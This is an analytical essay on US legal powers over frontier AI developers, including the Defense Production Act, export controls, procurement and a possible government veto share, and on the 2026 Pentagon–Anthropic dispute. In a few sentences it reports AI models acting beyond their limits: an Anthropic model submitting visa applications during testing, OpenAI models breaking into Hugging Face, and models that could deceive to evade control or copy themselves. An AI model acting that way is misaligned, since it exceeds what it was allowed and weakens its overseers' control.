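# Emergency powers over AI developers, and what a government veto share would add

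## What a veto share is and which powers it is compared with

Governments can direct a private company without owning any of it. In the United States, the president can order a firm to serve the military before its other customers, the Commerce Department can require a license to export a technology, and federal agencies can stop buying from a supplier they distrust. In 2026 the federal government used or threatened to use several of these powers against frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. President Donald Trump also said that year that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in the leading AI companies. Such a stake could take the form of a share with the right to veto company decisions. What would that right add to the government's existing powers to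 compel or block an AI company?

### A share that blocks

Lawyers usually call a veto share a golden share. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a share that gives its holder significant control or a veto over certain decisions. Golden shares spread through Europe in the 1980s and 1990s. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes how Britain and then other governments sold off utilities and defense firms but kept a single share with extraordinary rights.

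The term "golden share" has since come to be used more loosely. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies it to any partial equity stake that a government might take in an AI company. An ordinary stake brings dividends and votes in proportion to its size, while a veto share brings the right to block listed company decisions, whatever the holder's economic stake. The difference is large at a company with concentrated control. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. A government holding 5% of the ordinary stock would lose any general shareholder vote in which the founders stood together against it, but a veto share would let it block a listed decision without winning a vote.

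The best-known American example dates from June 2025, when the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Joe Biden had prohibited the purchase that January, but Donald Trump allowed it on conditions, one of which was a veto share for the US government. According to Friedman and colleagues, the government can block cuts to promised investment, a change of name or headquarters, reincorporation abroad, the transfer of production or jobs out of the country, material acquisitions of competing US businesses, and certain decisions on plant closures, trade, labor and foreign sourcing. It may also appoint one director, but it gets no other votes and no dividends. Britain negotiated a much narrower share in Royal Mail in 2025. Its main use, according to the law firm Freshfields, is to stop the company from moving its headquarters or tax residence abroad.

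A veto share lets a government block certain company decisions, but not order the company to act. The U.S. government can use its share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from idling certain mills, but not to order a new grade of steel or claim first place in the queue for an existing one. Similarly, a veto over model releases could keep an AI model off the market, but it could not make the developer train a model for the army or drop its usage restrictions, the contract terms in which a developer forbids certain uses of its model. In practice the distinction is less clear, because refusing to let a plant close is nearly the same as ordering it to stay open, and the holder of a veto can trade consent on one matter for a concession on another.

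A government can also hold a veto without a share. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the first day to block a model's release. Congress would have to create that veto by statute, which could cover every frontier developer at once, whereas a share binds one company on terms that it and the government agree on.

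### Power that works without use

Many laws have latent power, meaning that they influence a company even when the government does not use them, because it could. This makes it harder to compare a veto share with existing law. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has observed that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, quotes the remark to explain why a defense secretary can threaten a company without expecting to win in court.

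When the government threatens to act, a company's executives estimate the chance *p* that it will and the loss *L* if it does. They give way when doing so would cost less than *p* × *L*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a one-in-five chance of an order that would cost it $500 million in lost business, legal fees and delay. Avoiding the threat is then worth $100 million, so the company would make a concession that costs $60 million. Doubts about the government's legal authority lower *p* but rarely bring it to zero, and *L* includes the cost of litigating even if the company wins. Even a weak power can therefore win large concessions from a company that has much to lose from a fight.

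OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits this account. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. Days earlier, a government order aimed at foreign nationals had led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made regulatory uncertainty expensive. The report shows that a request was enough, but not how much OpenAI was influenced by the earlier order and how much by its wish for good relations with Washington.

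Veto shares also have an effect when they are not used. The European Union's Court of Justice held in its Volkswagen cases that special rights restrict investment even if the state has never used them. ECGI also cites a 2005 study by the consultancy Oxera on British water and electricity companies, where golden shares had capped any investor's votes at 15%. After those shares expired, buyers took over all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years. The caps applied automatically, so this is better evidence about fixed limits than about powers a minister can choose to use, but it does show that a share can hold back many takeovers without anyone casting a veto.

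### The powers already in place

The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the broadest of the American powers. Title I lets the president issue rated orders, which a company must fill before other customers' orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets. Title VII also lets the president demand information from industry.

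The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions involving a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on overseeing AI through the companies that rent out computing power, describes IEEPA as a possible basis for action against foreign users of American computers, but says the government has limited means of using those companies for oversight at home.

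Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends a technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists export controls among the ways a state with frontier developers can withdraw AI from states that depend on it.

The government's plainest power over a developer is purchasing. It can cancel a contract or designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars it from certain federal contracts. In its February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to do both and to invoke the DPA, as AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported.

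The U.S. Steel share came from another existing power, the review of foreign acquisitions by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The committee can attach conditions to the acquisitions it reviews, and the share was one such condition. It has nothing to review when an AI developer has no foreign buyer or investor.

### Seven yardsticks

Seven questions show how a veto share differs from these powers: who decides, what that person must find before acting, which decisions the power covers, how fast it takes effect, whom the government must tell, which court can review it, and when it expires.

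The DPA places its main powers in the president, who has delegated many of them to departments. By contrast, Spotlight PA (2025) found that U.S. Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is in office, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House answered that the share belongs to whoever is president, though the charter's wording is specific to Trump. In a November 2025 letter, Trump called himself the holder of the share and named an under secretary of commerce to exercise its powers.

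Findings are the statements of fact or judgment that a statute requires before officials may act. A rated order needs only the president's view that it is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) explains that to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs otherwise. Such findings can be brief. In a June 2026 memorandum on munitions and supply chains, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, Trump found that conditions existed "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Even a brief finding gives a court and Congress something to examine. The U.S. Steel clause depends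 on the government's consent rather than on findings.

A statute covers a type of transaction, such as a government order or an export, at every company that engages in it. A veto share applies to only one company, but it covers whatever matters the parties put on that company's list. These can include matters that no procurement or export law covers, such as the location of the headquarters.

How fast each power works depends on who has to act first. Under a statute, the company may act until the government stops it. A company that receives a DPA order can comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein notes courts can sometimes grant within days. If the company needs prior written consent, it has to wait until the holder of the veto share signs, and delay does the government little harm.

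An interagency committee reports to Congress on the use of Title I of the DPA, while information that the government collects from companies under the DPA may be treated as confidential. When a government holding a veto share refuses consent, it tells the company, and whether anyone else learns of the refusal depends on the terms of the share and the company's duties to disclose.

Federal district courts have jurisdiction over violations of the DPA, but Baker found surprisingly little litigation outside foreign investment cases, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. European judges have examined golden shares more closely. In a 2002 Belgian case, the Court of Justice accepted that a state could justify a golden share in the energy sector if the share was limited in scope and subject to effective judicial review. The court upheld only two of the arrangements it considered in its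 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013.

The sharpest contrast is that the U.S. Steel share is perpetual, while most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the act to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that during a lapse agencies cannot award new rated contracts, although they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones.

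### Redundant, or a real transfer of power

One view is that existing powers are so broad that a veto share would add little. Phil Gramm, a former senator, called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", as quoted in Schadlow's essay for the Hudson Institute. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention, though Grabow's main complaint is about subsidies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that the DPA, read literally, would let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalizing any company, but notes that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

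European history gives this view some support. ECGI summarizes a 2017 study by Benjamin Werner of how states responded when the Court of Justice ruled against their golden shares. Governments gave up the shares more readily where they had "protective equivalents", Werner's term for other powers that protected the same interest. France could give up its share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because it already screened foreign investment in energy. Britain gave up its shares in water and electricity companies because sectoral regulators oversaw those companies. By the same reasoning, a veto share in an AI developer would be unnecessary if the DPA, export controls and purchasing protect the same interests.

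The opposing view is that these powers are narrow, open to challenge and usable only under certain conditions. A rated order requires something to buy, an export control requires a foreign recipient, and IEEPA requires both a foreign interest and a declared emergency. The DPA's broad language is also largely untested. The Defense Department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. By default, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply. Courts may also apply the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast importance. Congress could also narrow the act. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, describes a bill that would limit the priorities power to declared emergencies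 and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

On this view, a veto share would move real power to the executive, because it would apply to ordinary corporate decisions without an emergency or a purchase. Werner's study supports this side too. Germany and Italy, which had no comparable fallback, fought for years to keep their special rights, and Germany rewrote its Volkswagen law in 2008 to preserve a 20% blocking minority. That effort suggests the special rights were not redundant.

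Both camps can accept Werner's finding, but they disagree about whether the government already has equivalent powers over AI. Those powers may be strong for sales to foreigners but weak for a domestic merger or a release to American customers. OpenAI's delay suggests that officials can get companies to do things that no statute explicitly requires, which supports the view that a veto share would be redundant. But this leverage depends on what companies believe the government could do, and it could shrink quickly if the government lost in court.

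### Why the United States is the main case

Leading frontier developers are American companies or belong to one, so US law reaches their headquarters, their contracts and much of their computing. The US government has also gone further than most Western governments in taking corporate stakes. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including veto shares. Proposals to add AI developers are already under discussion, for example in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). The United States therefore provides both sides of the comparison, with statutory powers that officials have tried on AI developers and a working veto share in another industry.

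Europe has decades of case law on golden shares, but mostly in utilities, energy and former state monopolies. China took golden shares in the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, but ECGI warns that these may be only the visible part of a wider network of state influence, which makes it hard to isolate the shares' own effect.

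## Requiring information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act

A government has to know what an AI company is doing before it can intervene. Title VII of the DPA lets the president require companies to provide this information, and the Commerce Department began using this power in January 2024 to question frontier AI developers about their models.

### How section 705 works

Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from "any person", including companies. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which exercises it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls. BIS can request information by regulation, by subpoena "or otherwise". It can demand regular reports, record-keeping and sworn testimony, and it can inspect a company's books, premises and property. The act does not specify whether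 a trained AI model counts as property. If it does count, officials could examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of it.

A request must help the government administer or enforce the DPA, for example by checking whether a company has filled a rated order. In 2003 Congress extended the power to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security, energy production and space. The president also has discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate".

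An official with the proper authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The executive applies these limits to itself, but a company could raise them in court if officials ignored them.

If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. A willful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine means little to a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the stronger deterrents are prison for executives and contempt sanctions that the statute does not cap.

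When a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. The rule protects trade secrets but also keeps the public from learning what the government knows. It does not specify how far one agency may share a report with another, which would matter if Commerce learned that a model could help someone design a pathogen and wanted health officials to prepare.

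### What developers had to report

President Biden applied this power to AI on October 30 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as broadly applicable AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples were models that help non-experts make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or use deception to evade human control.

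It is hard to tell before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster also had to report it if its machines had fast enough links and it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed. The cluster reports would therefore show the government who was able to train a reportable model, even before anyone had done so.

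Developers had to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior, including any that checked whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire, found software vulnerabilities or could copy itself.

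The order required companies to report under Section 4.2, but it did not require a model to pass any of these tests. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard either. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, nevertheless told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar".

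BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule that would have made the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year.

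BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The revocation removed the instruction to require the reports but did not change section 705, so a later president could restore the requirement with a new order.

### Whether the reporting has come back

Nothing since then appears to have revived mandatory AI reporting under section 705. The closest successor is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, whose cybersecurity provisions aim to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Defense One (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before its public release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and forbids agencies to impose licensing or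 preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes this as an attempt to give the government insight into advanced systems without a formal approval process.

Officials could learn more from thirty days with a model than from a questionnaire about it, but only if the developer agrees to provide the model. There is dispute over how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models were covered.

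The administration went further in October 2026, when its new AI task force told companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had triggered the directive by submitting visa applications during testing. A company that ignored the directive would risk the penalties in section 705 only if the government had issued it under the DPA. Even then, the section could support the demand for a report but not for a fix.

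Later that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). BIS could probably have asked for this information under its 2024 rule, which covered any activities related to training or developing a reportable model.

### Whether the act allows it

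Critics of the reporting requirement object that Congress passed the DPA to secure supplies, not to regulate safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, noted that concerns about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job displacement had driven Biden's order, while the authority for its testing and reporting rules came from a Cold War law on national defense. Buchanan's remark supports the critics' objection, because he described the requirement's purpose as public safety rather than supply. The duty to report every quarter, with no end date, was also a new use of section 705, which the government had used before 2023 mostly for limited surveys of defense industries.

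The government answered that BIS's industry surveys were the precedent. BIS has long surveyed industries at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, asking about employment, finances, supply chains and research. In the Federal Register, it argued that AI now belongs among those industries because makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether to invest in protection against adversaries who might use them.

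How well this argument works depends on what BIS asks for. Training plans and computing clusters are facts about industrial capability, which the sentence from 2003 covers almost word for word. Questions about the security of model weights also fit fairly well, because the military could not rely on a model that an enemy had tampered with. Demands for red-team results are harder to justify, because whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen has little to do with industry's capacity to supply the armed forces, though the government can point to homeland security in the definition of national defense. The weakest part of the rule was a catch-all for other information about safety or national security risks, which fits badly with the duty to define an inquiry's scope in advance. The complaint about endless reporting has less support in the text, since section 705 expressly allows the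 president to require reports and sets no limit on their number.

The critics are right that section 705 does not authorize full safety regulation, since it does not let officials set a safety standard or delay a release until they are satisfied with the results. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an agency would need new legislation to approve or refuse AI models, partly because of the major questions doctrine. That doctrine is a weaker argument against reporting, which demands much less of a company than approval does. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the dispute.

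### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Title VII also gives competing companies a way to share information and act together. Competitors who coordinate their production or release dates risk breaking antitrust law, and AI developers have been unsure whether they may even share safety test results. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the government initiated, approved and actively supervised.

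Under the U.S. Code, the president must first find that conditions could directly threaten the country's defense or the programs that prepare for it. After making that finding, the president can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, who normally needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies. That official must issue rules for how companies develop and carry out agreements, and chairs the meetings where they draft them. The government must announce these meetings at least seven days ahead and keep a verbatim transcript. An agreement takes effect only after the official certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive option could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. It expires after five years unless they renew it, and either of them can end it at any time.

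A company that relies on the defense must prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement, and it loses the defense if its purpose was to violate antitrust law. Participants must also open their records of the agreement to the government, so officials learn a good deal from running an agreement.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on munitions made the finding that section 708 requires. It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the authority to pursue agreements, The Jerusalem Post reported. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official for industrial policy, said the plan was to describe supply chain problems to munitions companies and let them "work together, essentially collude" on solutions (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

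That plan covers weapons suppliers, and an agreement among AI developers would probably need its own finding. The statute does not limit agreements to physical goods. In principle, developers could use one to exchange test results, or to delay a certain type of model together without fear that a customer or state attorney general would sue them. Such an agreement could affect releases far more directly than a reporting rule. But any developer could refuse to join, and those that joined would have less reason to delay their models if a major competitor stayed out.

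### Knowing without being able to stop

Under the proposed 2024 rule, a developer could have told BIS in April that it would start a large training run by October, answered every question, and then started the run regardless of what BIS thought of the answers. Section 705 would have penalized a developer for failing to provide information, but not for the training run.

The six months' notice would still have been valuable. Officials could have used the time to negotiate, prepare an order under another law, or gather the facts that such a law requires them to find. A threat to intervene is also more convincing when the company knows the government has accurate information about its plans.

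Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. With a reporting duty, the government might have learned about those models earlier, but the duty would not have let officials turn them off.

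## Compelling AI developers to supply under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the DPA lets the government direct whom a company supplies and in what order. This goes further than a demand for information, which leaves the company free to carry on as before once it has answered. Title I's main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president give government orders priority, make a company accept an order it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I to get Anthropic's AI model, Claude, without the company's usage restrictions.

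### Priority for government orders

The president can place a rated order whenever he or she considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense, without showing a shortage or declaring an emergency. Under the Commerce Department's rules, orders rated DO take priority over a supplier's ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX take priority over both. The supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order to an AI developer could also displace other customers of the cloud company that runs its models.

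The government pays for the work, but the company may not charge more than it does for comparable orders. If a rated order makes the company late in serving other customers, section 707 of the act protects it from their claims for damages.

Most of the Defense Department's uses of Title I are rated orders of this kind. Rozenshtein considers this power well established and says the orders already cover software and IT services. An AI developer under such an order would have to answer the military's requests first whenever computing power ran short.

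### Making a company accept an order

To keep suppliers from turning down priority orders, the act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone the president finds capable of performing it. The only other finding the president must make concerns national defense.

The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, gives suppliers some grounds for refusal. A company that cannot deliver by the requested date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. A company may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale or payment, or if the company does not supply the item or perform the service. It may also refuse to supply an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This could matter to AI developers, who often use their strongest models internally before selling access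 to them. However, Commerce can override any of the optional grounds and direct a company to accept an order. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize the order.

Suppliers have to respond to orders quickly. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that under similar energy rules the Interior Department adopted in December 2026, suppliers generally have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, ten for a DX order, and two days for certain emergency orders.

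A company that willfully refuses a valid order commits a crime that carries the same maximum penalty as defying a demand for information. The government can also ask a federal court to make the company comply.

The government has rarely used this power against a company determined to resist. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which GM had never produced. GM was already preparing to build them with a partner and did not contest the order in court, so the case is a limited precedent for forcing an unwilling company to make a new product.

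More recently, in March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed a single company, Sable Offshore, to restart an offshore oil field and pipeline system near Santa Barbara, California (U.S. Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit*, 2026). Earlier orders had usually covered a product across an entire industry. This one followed an appeal by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority*. California sued. In August a federal judge modified a consent decree so that the oil could keep flowing (Farah, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*, 2026). According to Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, the ruling was likely to embolden the administration but not to settle whether such orders are legal.

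The Sable case shows that officials are willing to use Title I to order one company to run a particular facility. It is less useful as a precedent against an AI developer. Sable wanted the order, and the objections came from a state. The order also relied on findings about maximizing domestic energy supplies, under a Title I clause that applies only to energy (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

### Allocation

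The third power lets the president decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and set conditions on that distribution, to the extent the president thinks national defense needs it. Commerce's rules provide for three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future defense orders, a directive requires it to take or refrain from some action, and an allotment caps how much of an item may go to a particular use.

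Suppose a developer runs its models on 1,000 servers and the military orders work that needs 50. A rated order puts that work first and leaves 950 servers for everyone else. A set-aside could reserve 300 servers for defense before the military ordered any work.

A company must comply with an allocation order and cannot reject it on the grounds available for rated orders, though it can ask Commerce for an exception. The criminal penalties are the same as for rated orders. The main safeguard is that the president must make an additional finding about scarcity and defense needs before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market.

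That finding fits computer chips better than AI models. A developer can copy a model at almost no cost, so the model is not scarce, although the computing power to run it may be. But the safeguard covers only a "material", and customers who use a model over the internet are arguably buying a service, so government lawyers could claim that the government does not need the finding.

During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. In a rare later use, the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Baker, the former military appeals judge, described the clause's broad wording as the kind that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". That wording is the government's best textual argument, but the government would have few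 precedents to show a skeptical judge.

### The ultimatum of February 24

In early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work. The Pentagon had accepted usage restrictions in its contract with Anthropic, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave him until Friday evening to grant the military unfettered access, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

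Hegseth threatened to cut the Pentagon's ties with Anthropic and declare it a supply-chain risk, which would force many other contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work. Alternatively, the Pentagon could invoke the DPA to make Anthropic tailor the model to the military's needs. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to have Anthropic adapt Claude "without any safeguards".

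Rozenshtein found it hard to reconcile the two threats, since one treated Claude as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it. The threats are not strictly contradictory, because a product can be valuable even if its supplier is unreliable. But a judge would have wanted to know why the Pentagon needed to compel access to a model it was ready to bar from its contractors' systems.

Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company instead of invoking the act, so no court had to decide what Title I allows. The episode also shows a limit to Baker's point that having the authority available can be leverage enough. Lawyers took the threat of a DPA order seriously, but it did not sway Anthropic, which considered the two uses unacceptable and knew that the Pentagon had no ready replacement. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, but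 before Hegseth's threat became public, so their agreement is poor evidence that the threat worked.

### The government's case

The government appeals to democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the military may fight and what surveillance is legal, but they do not choose the head of an AI company. Hegseth told Amodei that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions or object to individual uses.

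The concern is more serious for an AI model than for most military equipment. A manufacturer that has delivered an aircraft usually has no say over its next mission, whereas a developer can keep updating its model and may be able to restrict access. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir about the use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied this and said that the company's limits had never interfered with the Pentagon's work. Even if Amodei was right, a commander might reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that could object during an operation.

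The Pentagon can buy from someone else or build its own system, so a company that declines to sell it something does not set military policy. A promise to stay within the law also protects people only as far as the law does. Rozenshtein points out that Congress has not set substantive rules for military AI, and argues that it should, instead of leaving the matter to the Pentagon or Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if such rules had been in place.

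Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse contracts with usage restrictions, but a weaker reason to force a company to drop the restrictions, because elected officials must also act within the powers Congress has given them. Whether those powers cover this case depends on what the officials demanded.

### Demanding faster access

If the Pentagon had asked only for faster access to the existing Claude, it would have had a very strong case. None of the optional grounds for refusal would have applied, because Anthropic already sold the Pentagon this service and the Pentagon would have kept to the agreed terms and paid the usual price. Anthropic could have said that it lacked the computing power to deliver on time, but it would then have had to offer the earliest date it could meet.

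The constitutional and statutory objections are weak here too, because Congress clearly authorized priority orders and agencies have placed them for decades. But faster access would not have resolved the dispute, since the Pentagon still could not have used Claude for the two purposes Anthropic refused to allow.

### Demanding the same model without restrictions

The Pentagon could instead have demanded the same Claude without the contractual restrictions. This is probably the closest of the three legal disputes, and its outcome depends on whether the restrictions are part of the product.

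The government would argue that Claude with usage restrictions and Claude without them are the same product, because the model would have the same weights and capabilities and only the contract would change. Anthropic would answer that it sells Claude with usage restrictions and offers no one an unrestricted version. If a court agreed with Anthropic, the company could reject a rated order for unrestricted Claude on the grounds that it does not supply it.

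Anthropic could also call its restrictions "regularly established terms of sale", which the Pentagon was refusing to meet. But Anthropic was willing to adapt those terms for the Pentagon, so the government could say they were negotiable. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that Claude's military version was custom software, not the kind of commercial product whose delivery the DPA can speed up. This argument would not help much against an order for more of that version, since Anthropic was already supplying it.

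The government's better route is the allocation power, because the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate. Read literally, this language could let the president require a supplier to drop its usage restrictions. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI systems, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is contested but thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

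A court might still read the clause more narrowly. To allocate something normally means to decide who gets how much of it, so a court could allow only conditions that serve that task, such as requiring a buyer to use scarce copper only for shells. The government's reading would let the president rewrite almost any term of any sale by calling the new contract an allocation.

The major questions doctrine helps Anthropic, though perhaps not decisively. The Supreme Court had just used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress plainly intended some compulsion, since the DPA exists to let presidents direct parts of the economy, and that an order to one company is a small matter. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also written that the doctrine does not reflect how Congress usually legislates on national security. Anthropic would ask the court to consider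 the power behind the order, which would cover every supplier in the country.

Winning this argument might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because a developer also trains its model to refuse certain requests, and changing the contract would not remove those refusals.

### Demanding a retrained model

The Pentagon could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the refusals, but that demand would have had a much weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks like a new product.

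Several agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, believe the DPA lets the government force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had wanted to grant that power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The DPA's requirement that a company be "capable" of performing a contract gives the agencies some support, since Anthropic is capable of retraining its own model. The government could also point to the DPA's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. But that definition could allow the government to buy development work without allowing it to force a company to do the work.

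The major questions doctrine applies most strongly to an order that makes a company redesign its main product against its own judgment, because courts would have to find that power in general words about contracts and services. The closest precedents are the cases in which the FBI tried to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after someone else found a way into the phone. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple help, concluding that Congress had decided against giving the government that power.

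These cases do not bind a court considering a DPA order. They arose under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers, and no appeals court decided the issue. The government would begin with a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows it to compel companies. Anthropic could still cite the cases as evidence that judges hesitate to make a company build something that undermines its own product, even when the government has an urgent reason.

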